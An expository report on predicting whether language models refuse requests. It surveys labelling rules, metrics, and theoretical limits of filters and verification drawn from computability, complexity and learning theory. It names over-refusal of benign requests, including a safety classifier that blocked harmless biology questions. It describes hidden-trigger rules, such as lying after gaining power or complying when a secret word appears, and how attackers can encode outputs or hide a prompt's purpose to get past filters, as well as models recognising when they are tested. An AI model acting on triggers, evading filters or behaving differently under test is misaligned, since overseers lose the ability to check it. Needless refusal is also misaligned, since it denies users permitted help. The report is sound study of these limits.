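# Predicting Whether a Language Model Will Refuse a Request, and the Claimed Limits of Such Prediction

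## What is predicted, from what information, and how success is measured

Developers train commercial language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon, but the models still answer some of these and refuse other requests they should answer. Refusal prediction is the attempt to forecast, before a model writes its answer, whether it will refuse. Researchers have run experiments on this since 2023. Others use theorems about computation and learning to argue that such forecasts cannot succeed in general. The two groups sometimes mean different things by "predict" and "refuse".

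### One request and its possible answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite two grams of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. Either a pyrotechnician or someone building a bomb might want this information. OpenAI's model o3 answered in full, with figures. When the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 declined in one sentence. Given the original wording, o3's successor GPT-5 declined to supply the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A model could also give all the figures and add a warning about explosives law.

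Whether an answer counts as a refusal depends on the labelling rule, and published rules conflict. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, sorted ChatGPT's answers by hand into eight types and then collapsed these into two. They counted an answer as a refusal even if it disavowed itself and then proceeded anyway. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the label "partial refusal" for an answer that complies but adds a disclaimer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, would label the same answer full compliance. They consider only whether the answer delivers what the user wanted, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the content, or do the reverse.

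Labelling rules differ on how to classify an answer that offers something safer without saying no. Reuter and Schulze count it as a refusal, and Li and colleagues count it as non-compliance. Under the labelling instructions in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), only an explicit decline counts as a refusal, so a lecture or a safer substitute alone does not. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls general, non-actionable information without any refusal wording "partial compliance", but groups it with refusals in its user study.

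These cases are common. Of the 646 answers that Reuter and Schulze labelled as refusals, only 346 were outright rejections; most of the rest answered a different, more acceptable question. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design requests to 19 models and graded each answer on a five-level scale. It found 52.8% full compliance, 15.8% partial compliance, 1.1% indirect refusal, 29.1% direct refusal and 1.3% non-responsive answers. The refusal rate is therefore 29% if only direct refusals count and 47% if everything short of full compliance does. The choice of rule also changes the measured accuracy of forecasts, sometimes greatly.

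A rule for what counts as a refusal must also settle whether inability counts and whether the model itself has to be what refused. On the first question, *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals based on a lack of capability from those based on a law or a policy. The second question arises with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's documentation, a safety classifier separate from the model can block a request, and the service then reports "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Customers can choose to send blocked requests to a less capable model, which may well answer them. For this reason, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. One set included the substitute model's answers, and the other treated every refusal as a failure. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier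 to block fewer benign requests, so a forecast that was right at launch could be wrong by the end of the summer even though the model itself had not changed.

Once the rule is fixed, labelling is fairly reliable. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, two authors independently coded 100 answers as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, and agreed on every one. GPT-5.5, used as an automatic judge, matched the human labels on 95 of the 100. A forecaster tested against machine labels can therefore gain or lose points because of the judge's mistakes.

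In this report, refusal means declining all or part of a request, and compliance means carrying it out. The exact line between them depends on the rule each study uses.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole request in a single pass through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are its activations, and the result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of an entire answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the request and on the tokens before it:

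P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

Chance enters when the software draws each token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. Near zero, the software always takes the most likely token. At ordinary settings, the model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. Each request therefore has a refusal rate, which is the share of answers that are refusals when the request is repeated under fixed settings.

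The probabilities for the first token of a response can already indicate whether the model will refuse. In a test with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, *SDialog* (2025) found that the token "I", as in "I cannot", had an average probability of 0.95 after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calculates a refusal probability by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. This method misses refusals worded differently and counts as refusals any answers that open with an apology but then comply.

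Models learn to refuse mostly during safety training, which comes after they have learned to write. Developers show the model examples of good answers to sensitive requests, then reward it for answers that meet their policy. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI based o3's reward on whether it had correctly refused, whereas GPT-5's reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, a curt refusal scores low, and a refusal with good alternatives can score high. This training favours answers that combine refusal with help, which are the hardest to label as either refusal or compliance. Among the refusals that Li and colleagues collected from 16 models, 39% included substantive help of some other kind.

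Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that an ordinary chat model chooses between refusing and complying at the boundary between the request and the first word of the reply. A model with hidden reasoning can make that choice at any point in the reasoning. When the experimenters held one reasoning text fixed, the outcome varied much less from run to run, so part of the decision had been made during the reasoning. For such a model, "before it answers" could mean before or after the reasoning, and a forecast made after it is probably easier.

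### Three different claims

A point prediction is a forecast of whether one particular answer will be a refusal or compliance. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested such predictions by having a model predict whether it would refuse a request, then giving it the same request in a fresh conversation.

A rate prediction estimates how often a model will refuse a request. Weidener and colleagues measured such rates by running every request five times on each model at temperature 0.7. Five runs can only yield multiples of 20%, so a correct forecast of 30% could never match the measurement exactly. Random sampling also limits the accuracy of point predictions in a way that does not apply to rate predictions. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time, someone who knows this rate exactly will still mispredict about three answers in ten.

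A guarantee is a proved statement about every case in a stated class. An example is a proved limit on how many unsafe answers a model will give to restricted requests, which are requests the developer wants refused or answered only safely. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, say that no such limit is available in practice. They conclude that nobody can predict that the answer to a restricted request will be safe "before it is actually generated and inspected".

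The mathematics behind that sentence concerns guarantees, specifically worst-case limits on the number of mistakes, though the sentence sounds like a denial of point prediction. Impossibility proofs generally show that no algorithm, or no fast one, meets some standard on every input, and a few contrived inputs are enough to establish that. Such a proof implies nothing about the share of ordinary requests on which a forecaster succeeds, unless it also shows that the hard inputs are common.

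Experiments have the opposite limitation. They count successes on a sample of requests, for particular models at a particular time. Gondil's 300 requests can show that point prediction works well on similar requests, but they cannot support a guarantee, because the failures may be among requests that nobody tried. A forecaster can be right 95% of the time even if a theorem rules out guarantees, so neither result refutes the other.

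### What the forecaster may look at

The easiest information to get is the text of the request, and Reuter and Schulze trained their forecaster on that alone. A developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open model, can also record the activations during the first pass and use them to train a probe, a small classifier that detects or predicts some property. A third option is to ask the model itself, as Gondil did. The last is to study what produced the behaviour, either the training data or the written rules that the developer wanted the model to follow.

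A predictor that uses any of these can easily end up detecting harmful requests rather than forecasting refusals. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) followed internal signals in a model handling unsafe clinical requests. A signal of safety concern appeared while the model read 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, all six harmful requests it went on to answer, and none of 20 benign ones. The sample is tiny, but a detector built on that signal would have scored very well against the benign requests while being unable to tell the refused requests from the six harmful ones that the model answered.

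The simplest way to predict whether a model will refuse a request is to run it and see what it does. At temperature zero, on software that gives identical results each time, this is always right. At higher temperatures, one run gives a single sample, and repeated runs give an estimate of the refusal rate. Prediction is therefore interesting only when the forecast must come before the answer exists, use much less computation than producing it, or cover requests that nobody has sent yet. Reading the first-token probabilities is a borderline case, since it requires a full pass over the request but no written answer. Studies differ in where they draw this line, and an accuracy figure means little without knowing how much of the model's own computation the forecaster was allowed to use.

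### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that are correct. It must be compared with the base rate, the frequency of each outcome in the test set. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 requests and refuses 10. A forecaster that ignores the requests and always predicts compliance is 90% accurate but identifies none of the refusals.

Real base rates can be far more lopsided. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused none of the benign requests on sensitive subjects when tested without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before a conversation. On the company's own website, with a system prompt, it refused 0.34%. A constant forecast of compliance is therefore right more than 99% of the time. On harmful requests, 94.67% of answers were harmless without the system prompt and 99.53% were harmless on the website,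 so a constant forecast of "harmless" scores nearly as well. (Harmless is again a different label from refused, since an answer that declined to name a drug dose but went on to describe the injection procedure could fail this test.) Requests labelled "borderline" can also have a lopsided base rate. Gondil's borderline requests drew refusals 0.3% of the time, while the next category up, "likely harmful", drew them 57% of the time.

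Two other measures use the forecaster's stated probabilities. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well they rank requests. It is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request received a higher stated probability of refusal than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 40% of the requests given a 40% chance of refusal are refused. A common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between stated and observed rates across the groups, weighted by group size.

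Suppose that 20 of the same 100 requests look suspicious, and that the model refuses 8 of those 20 and 2 of the other 80. If a stated probability above 50% counts as predicting refusal, three forecasters might do as follows.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of refusal | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 10% for every request | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Careful | 40% for the suspicious 20, 2.5% for the rest | 90% | 0.83 | 0 |
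| Alarmist | 80% for the suspicious 20, 5% for the rest | 86% | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The AUC of 0.83 comes from the 900 possible pairs of one refused and one answered request. The careful forecaster ranks 624 of these correctly, ties on 252 and gets 24 wrong. Counting each tie as half, (624 + 126) / 900 is 0.83. Its accuracy is no better than that of the constant forecaster, which doesn't distinguish between requests. The constant forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is no evidence of skill. The alarmist ranks requests exactly as well as the careful forecaster but has the lowest accuracy of the three, which rescaling its probabilities would fix.

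### Who wants the forecasts

The right measure of success depends on who uses the prediction. For a developer, a forecast can save money. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) argues for characterising an answer before or early in its generation to cut computing cost and delay. An occasional error does little harm there, but it matters more to users who build a model into a longer process. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated protein design, a refusal at any step ends the run rather than degrading the result, so a researcher choosing between models needs reliable refusal rates for that kind of task in advance. An auditor who has to certify a model needs calibrated rates under a stated labelling rule. For the gravest harms, calibrated rates may not be enough, and the auditor would want a guarantee.

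Attackers need only one request to get through and can usually try again, so a forecaster that ranks requests from most to least promising is useful to them even if its accuracy is poor. Spelda and Stritecky argue on these grounds that unpredictability is partly welcome, since it would hurt attackers more than legitimate users. Their argument depends on attackers not having access to the safe responses used in training.

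## Arguments from undecidability and from finite testing

The oldest proofs about the limits of predicting programs come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. They predate language models by decades, and several authors have applied them to AI. A separate argument, from the philosophy of science, is that no finite set of tests can show which rule a model follows. The underlying theorems are widely accepted, but people disagree about how much they imply about a particular model's response to a particular request.

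### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and an input for it, and always correctly determines whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such algorithm exists.

Suppose a program H could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H's answer is "stops", and it stops if H's answer is "loops". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers, so H is wrong about D and therefore cannot exist. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

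Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. It concerns properties that depend only on how a program responds to each possible input. Whether a program ever prints a certain sentence is such a property, but the length of its code is not. The theorem states that every property of this kind is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

The proof turns any halting question into a question about the behaviour of interest. Take a program p that may or may not halt, and build a new program q that does the following, whatever request it receives:

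1. It runs p, showing nothing to the user.
2. If p finishes, it prints instructions for making a bomb.

The new program, q, prints the bomb instructions if and only if p halts. A perfect predictor of whether a program will print such instructions could therefore be used to determine whether p halts, for every p, which Turing proved impossible. If p searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and halts when it finds one, predicting q's output would settle the conjecture. Running q gives an answer only if the instructions appear, and until then an observer cannot tell whether they ever will.

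### From programs to AI systems

An AI model is a program, so the same construction seems to apply to it. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They ask whether a verifier could read the code of any model and determine whether the judge would accept all its outputs. To show that none could, they describe a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, just as D does with H.

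They do not conclude that safe AI is impossible. Their result concerns arbitrary models, and an engineer can instead build a model from parts with proved properties. If a model always halts, the engineer can also run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with a harmless dummy. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part.

In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to filters on a model's outputs. Whether a program is malware depends on its behaviour, and the theorem implies that no filter can judge this correctly for every program. They concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" in practice, because real computers have limited memory and models produce bounded outputs.

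They offer a different argument for bounded text. A user may ask for the answer in a code that only the user can reverse, so any harmless-looking text might be an encoded harmful one. A filter that does not know the code must allow everything or block everything. The argument assumes that the model can carry out whatever encoding the user describes. It also sets a severe standard, under which a weather report is forbidden because some code would turn it into instructions for making a weapon.

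Glukhov and colleagues do not claim the same impossibility for filters on inputs, which are closer to refusal forecasting. But they write that when a request contains program-like instructions, "the outcome can only be determined by running the model". Rice's theorem does not show this, because it rules out only a method that works for all programs, not shortcuts that work for a particular model.

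Yampolskiy (2019) argues more broadly in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even knowing its goals. Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem as a related result, but the proof, which is by contradiction, does not use it. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

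A person who can predict a system's decisions can also match them only if the predictions cover every decision in full detail. Someone who correctly forecasts that a chess program will turn down a draw has not shown that they could choose its moves. A refusal forecast is a single yes or no about an answer that may run to a thousand words, and a correct forecast does not require the ability to write that answer. Yampolskiy allows for such limited predictions. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves but could foresee that it would try to win, and the thesis explicitly permits statistical prediction that is better than chance.

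In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the standard reply to arguments from the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. They think this reply is less comforting for AI, because a language model with external storage can in principle run any program, and because the burden of proof lies with whoever calls a system safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) still uses the halting argument, along with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to derive "irreducible and unpredictable behavior" in sufficiently powerful models.

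Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also propose an argument that does not depend on halting. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before going through it. If a simple method could predict whether the system will act safely, the system could apply that method to itself and learn the result early, so they conclude that no such method exists. They admit that the assumption rests on intuition. It also excludes only certainty, so a forecaster that is right 95% of the time would not contradict it. It is also unclear how much deliberation a refusal involves, since an ordinary chat model makes the choice at the start of its reply, without writing out any reasons.

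### When a perfect filter exists

The most careful treatment of filters is Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report from November 2026. Their definitions are these:

- A *generator* is a computable function G. Given a prompt u and a seed r, which stands for all the random choices, it returns an output G(u, r). The generator is *full* if every finite string of symbols is its output for some prompt and seed.
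- A *policy* B is a set of forbidden strings. All other strings are permitted.
- A *guard* is a computable function F(u, w) that reads the prompt u and the output w, and returns 1 to block the output or 0 to pass it. It is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted output, and *exact* if it does both.

Their Theorem 1 assumes a full generator. An exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether a string is forbidden. If B is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many outputs. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted outputs, and a permissive guard errs only by letting forbidden ones through.

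If an algorithm decides B, an exact guard can use it. Conversely, if F is an exact guard, we can use it to decide B. To find out whether a string w is forbidden, we run G on all pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order until it produces w. The search must end because the generator is full. We then give F that prompt together with w, and F classifies w correctly because it is exact.

If B is undecidable, this procedure must err on infinitely many strings, whatever guard it uses. If it erred on only finitely many, someone could add a list of those strings and reverse the verdict on each, and the corrected procedure would decide B. If the guard is sound, it lets no forbidden output through, so all the errors are permitted outputs that it blocked.

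Whether a guard can enforce a policy without error depends on the policy. A list of banned phrases is decidable, so an exact guard exists. Policies that forbid all false sentences of arithmetic and no true ones are undecidable, and so are policies that forbid programs for what they do when run with no time limit. A small change can affect whether a policy is decidable. For example, "this program never takes a harmful action" is undecidable, but restricting the claim to the program's first million steps makes it decidable, because a guard can run the program for that long and check.

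Amer and colleagues themselves describe the theorem's limits. A model that stops after a maximum number of symbols has only finitely many possible outputs, so a guard that stores a list of the forbidden ones is exact. A perfect guard therefore exists for each length limit, even if the policy is undecidable. But for such a policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard from the length limit, since it would decide the original policy. The guard may also be far too large to build.

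They also prove nothing about how often a guard errs in practice. Worst-case error is the error on whichever output is hardest for the guard, while average-case error weights each output by how often it occurs. If a policy is undecidable, any guard, even one that makes random choices, is wrong at least half the time on some output. Its average-case error can still be very low, because the infinitely many errors may fall on strings that almost never occur.

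Amer and colleagues show that a guard can block every forbidden output while rarely blocking a permitted one. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small positive number δ, some finite set of strings has total probability above 1 − δ. The guard passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else, so the probability that it blocks a permitted output is less than δ. Such a guard exists for every policy, decidable or not, although there is no general method for finding it.

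An attacker can make the average misleading, since attackers look for exactly the outputs on which the guard fails. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum loss when that happens. If no loss is negative, then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is then at least 0.001 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $0.50 per use, or $500,000 over a million uses. This bound stays the same even if the guard misjudges only one in a billion outputs in ordinary use. The inequality also holds for decidable policies, so the danger from attackers does not come from undecidability. Estimating the size of that danger requires measuring α, σ and λ.

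### One model with a length limit

Rice's theorem covers all programs, and Theorem 1 covers generators that can produce every string. Forecasting a refusal concerns one fixed model with limited input and output length. Such a model always stops, so the halting problem does not arise. At temperature zero, running the model shows whether it refuses. At higher temperatures, the exact refusal rate is the sum of the probabilities of every possible refusal. This sum is finite but has far too many terms to compute.

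One reply is that tools and external memory remove the length limit. Melo and colleagues make this point about agents, which are models that run in a loop and take actions until a task is done. Each call to the model halts, but the loop may not. For example, a user could ask an agent to run program p and, if p ever finishes, carry out a restricted request. If the agent goes along with this and nothing limits its running time, predicting whether it will ever comply requires predicting whether p halts. However, the agent might refuse at once. Limiting the number of steps, as Melo and colleagues recommend, would also make the question decidable.

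A stronger reply is that a finite check can still be infeasible. Checking a model on every possible input of L bits takes 2^L runs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different requests of just 20 tokens, so nobody will show that a model refuses every restricted request by testing them all. Several recent papers therefore claim intractability instead of undecidability, meaning that an answer exists but takes too long to compute.

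In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that deployed models with fixed context windows and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem. For these models, the relevant result is that verifying a property of a neural network over all its inputs is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method can do this quickly for every network. This is again a worst-case result, and a given network may be easier to verify. The result also concerns behavior on all inputs, whereas finding out what a network does on one input takes a single run.

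Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Verifying one fixed, finite system is decidable but can be PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Verifying a property across all possible finite hardware configurations is undecidable, by a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the guarantee across all configurations is the one that matters, because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them.

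Neither half has much bearing on refusals. The PSPACE-hardness comes from letting the safety specification vary, whereas "did the model refuse?" is one fixed specification. (Gumbau Mezquita also overstates the hardness by asserting that if P differs from PSPACE, no sub-exponential procedure exists. The assumption implies only that no polynomial-time procedure exists.) The result over all hardware would matter for a forecaster that had to cover every possible model, but a developer needs a forecast only for each new version it releases.

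The result closest to refusal forecasting concerns filters that screen prompts before they reach the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can distinguish prompts that will produce harmful output from innocent ones. Roughly, a prompt's purpose can be hidden so that uncovering it takes a lot of computation. The model can do that computation, but a filter that must run much faster than the model cannot.

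Length limits do not weaken this argument, because it is about how much computation is needed and does not depend on infinite sets of strings. A main reason to forecast refusals is also that doing so takes little computation. But the theorem proves only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct may behave in a contrived way. They point to computer security flaws that looked artificial at first and later led to real thefts. Those cases are a fair warning about attackers, but they are not evidence about ordinary requests. The main theorem also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals, so it does not cover a probe that reads the model's activations. The 2026 ICLR version has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

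### Tests that fit endlessly many rules

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues from the limits of testing, without using computability theory. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules. The date has now passed without a takeover, which eliminates the second rule but not the infinitely many similar rules with later dates.

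The trigger need not be a date. A model that always refuses requests for nerve-agent recipes and one that refuses them unless the request mentions a certain village will both refuse in every test that leaves out the village. Arvan concludes that no amount of testing can reliably show that a model is aligned, and that studying its internals does not help, because that evidence is also finite.

This is a version of the new riddle of induction, which Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the riddle is why we should expect emeralds examined after that time to be green rather than blue. Some answers appeal to simplicity. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, bases a solution on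 the complexity of a theory's assumptions, and argues that this notion only makes sense together with an account of what counts as a direct measurement.

If the riddle ruled out all prediction, it would rule out prediction in physics too. The opening post of *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection. Past observations of gravity fit infinitely many theories on which gravity stops working next year, and people sensibly ignore those theories. The post argues that preferring simple theories is safe when predicting nature but not when predicting language models, because their training can have complex and unintended effects.

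This point has some merit. Training rewards a model for its behaviour on training examples, and does not directly distinguish between rules that agree on all of them. A developer also has reason to suspect that a model may behave differently outside tests, because models, unlike emeralds, can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. But these are reasons to doubt particular tests, and they need their own evidence. The number of rival rules is not such evidence, because it is infinite for every subject.

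Agarwal gives a numerical version of the argument. A toy system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so tests elsewhere cannot tell them apart. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

But a tester who knows that the limit is 0.05 can try that input and immediately tell the two systems apart. Agarwal's general bound depends on placing the limit after the tester has chosen the inputs. A verifier who can inspect the system's internals can also read θ directly. The example therefore shows that finite testing fails when the tester does not know where behaviour might change and cannot inspect the system.

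A commenter in the *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* discussion gives a real example of checking a system by looking inside it. Nobody could test a chip's division circuit on every pair of numbers in a lifetime. After a flawed divider led to a $475 million recall in 1994, Intel turned to formal verification, which proves from the design that a circuit is correct. Having too many cases to test therefore does not by itself rule out a guarantee. Language models are much harder to verify this way because a model's rule for refusing emerges from training and nobody has written it down, whereas engineers design a divider to meet a specification.

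Finite tests can also support a forecast without identifying the rule. Suppose a forecaster makes no mistakes on 300 requests drawn at random from ordinary use. If its true error rate on such requests were 1%, it would predict all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. An error rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, however many rules fit the 300 results. This reasoning assumes that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. It fails when an attacker chooses requests deliberately, when the task is of a new kind, or when the model behaves differently under test. Arvan's argument is strong in those cases, but it is not a general objection to forecasting ordinary refusals.

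### Which conclusions apply to refusals

Most of these papers are about evaluating finished outputs or whole models rather than individual requests. This matters because asking whether a model will ever do something unsafe covers every input it could receive, while asking whether it will refuse a particular request covers only one. For a fixed model with length limits, the arguments bear on the main forecasting questions as follows.

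| Question | What the arguments establish |
| --- | --- |
| Will it refuse this request? | Running the model gives the answer at temperature zero, so undecidability does not apply. |
| How often will it refuse this request? | Repeated runs can estimate the rate. None of the theorems limits their accuracy. |
| Can a much cheaper filter that reads only the text be right about every request? | Not for every model, if the result of Ball and colleagues extends from harmful output to compliance. |
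| Will it refuse every restricted request? | The question is decidable in principle, but there are too many requests to check, and no known method is fast for all networks. |

The extension in the third row probably holds, but it doesn't follow directly from the theorem by Ball and colleagues. They prove it for harmful output, and a harmless answer isn't always a refusal. Their construction should also work for a model that follows a concealed instruction to refuse or comply.

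Undecidability can also enter through the labelling rule. If only an explicit decline counts as a refusal, the label depends mostly on the answer's form, and Amer and colleagues' result on banned phrases suggests that an algorithm can assign it. Li and colleagues instead ask whether the answer delivers what the user wanted. If the user wanted a program, applying that rule exactly means determining whether the model's program does what the user wanted, which is undecidable in general. A forecaster could then have to predict labels that no algorithm can always assign correctly, even though the model's answer is easy to obtain.

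None of this sets a minimum error rate for forecasts about ordinary requests. The halting arguments also do not cover the setting Spelda and Stritecky use, in which a learner sees answers one at a time and tries to limit its mistakes.

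## The argument that mistakes in safe responses cannot be bounded in advance

Spelda and Stritecky chose this setting because they wanted a result about models as developers actually train them. They regard the argument from Rice's theorem as important but hard to apply to real models. They argue that it can take an unreasonable amount of computing time to work out in advance how many mistakes a model will make in responding to a restricted request. They therefore deny that anyone can predict a safe response before it exists.

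The paper is still a preprint. Spelda and Stritecky posted it to the PhilSci Archive, a philosophy of science repository, in July 2025 and have not revised it there. Spelda's staff page at Charles University lists no published version.

### Learning one label at a time

Online learning is a game played in rounds. In each round, an adversary presents an item, the learner guesses whether its label is yes or no, and the adversary reveals the correct label. The learner tries to make as few wrong guesses as possible. An adversary free to choose any label could contradict every guess, so the labels must all follow one rule from a fixed list. The learner knows the list beforehand but not which rule the labels follow.

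A mistake bound is a number of wrong guesses that the learner never exceeds, whichever rule is true and whatever items the adversary picks. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a simple way to get one, called halving. The learner always guesses the label given by most of the rules that fit the labels so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner that starts with N rules makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which means at most nine for 1,000 rules.

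Suppose the items are two tokens, "sorry" and "instead", and the rules are four possible responses. A token's label is yes if the response contains it.

| Response | Contains "sorry"? | Contains "instead"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | no | no |
| B | no | yes |
| C | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes |

The learner knows this table but not which response the adversary has in mind. The adversary asks about "sorry" first. If the learner guesses yes, the adversary answers no, which leaves A and B. If the learner guesses no, the adversary answers yes, which leaves C and D. Either way, the two remaining responses differ on "instead", so the adversary can contradict the next guess too. After two mistakes only one response is left, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

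A mistake tree shows all the ways this game can go:

```
               "sorry"?
            no /      \ yes
      "instead"?      "instead"?
      no /  \ yes     no /  \ yes
        A    B          C    D
```

Each fork is an item and each branch is a label. The adversary can force a mistake at every level if every path from top to bottom matches some rule on the list. The Littlestone dimension of a list of rules is the depth of the deepest tree with this property, which here is 2. Littlestone proved that this number is the smallest mistake bound any learner can achieve, ignoring computing time.

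If the list contains only response D, the learner knows every label before the adversary asks. It therefore makes no mistakes, and the dimension is 0 regardless of D's length.

A long list can also have a small dimension. In one of Littlestone's examples, the list has one rule for each item, and each rule labels its own item yes and all others no. The learner guesses no until its first mistake, which reveals the correct rule, so it makes at most one mistake even if the list has a billion rules.

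The Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves the best possible bound. It works like halving, but predicts the label given by the group of rules with the higher Littlestone dimension instead of the larger group. Littlestone lists nine rules for which this makes a difference. On one item, five rules give the label no and four give yes. The five can cause only one further mistake, but the four can cause two. Halving guesses no and may make three mistakes in total, whereas the Standard Optimal Algorithm guesses yes and never makes more than two. However, it must calculate Littlestone dimensions in every round.

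### From safe responses to an unknown bound

Spelda and Stritecky treat each response a model could give as a rule, and each token as an item. Both are finite in number, so a far larger version of the table above could in principle hold every label. Some responses are safe, and each restricted request has a safest response. They assume that the model can produce it, because its developers trained it to.

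The learner is the model itself, limited to in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the text of a prompt without any further training. At each step it considers what it has written so far and a candidate token, and guesses whether the token belongs in the response. If A(zₜ) is its guess about the token at step t, and C\*(zₜ) is the label that the safest response gives that token, then

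mistakes = the number of steps t at which A(zₜ) ≠ C\*(zₜ).

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Whatever the learner, its worst-case number of mistakes over the safe responses is at least their Littlestone dimension.
2. The Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves exactly this number, so the dimension is the best possible bound.
3. No algorithm can calculate the dimension, or even approximate it closely, in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, proved the part about approximation by assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that even algorithms that use chance need exponential time for the logic problem 3-SAT. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential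 Time Refutation*, and the randomised version falls with it.
4. Nobody can therefore find the bound in a reasonable time, and the Standard Optimal Algorithm is too slow to find the safest response.
5. It is therefore difficult to predict the model's bad responses.

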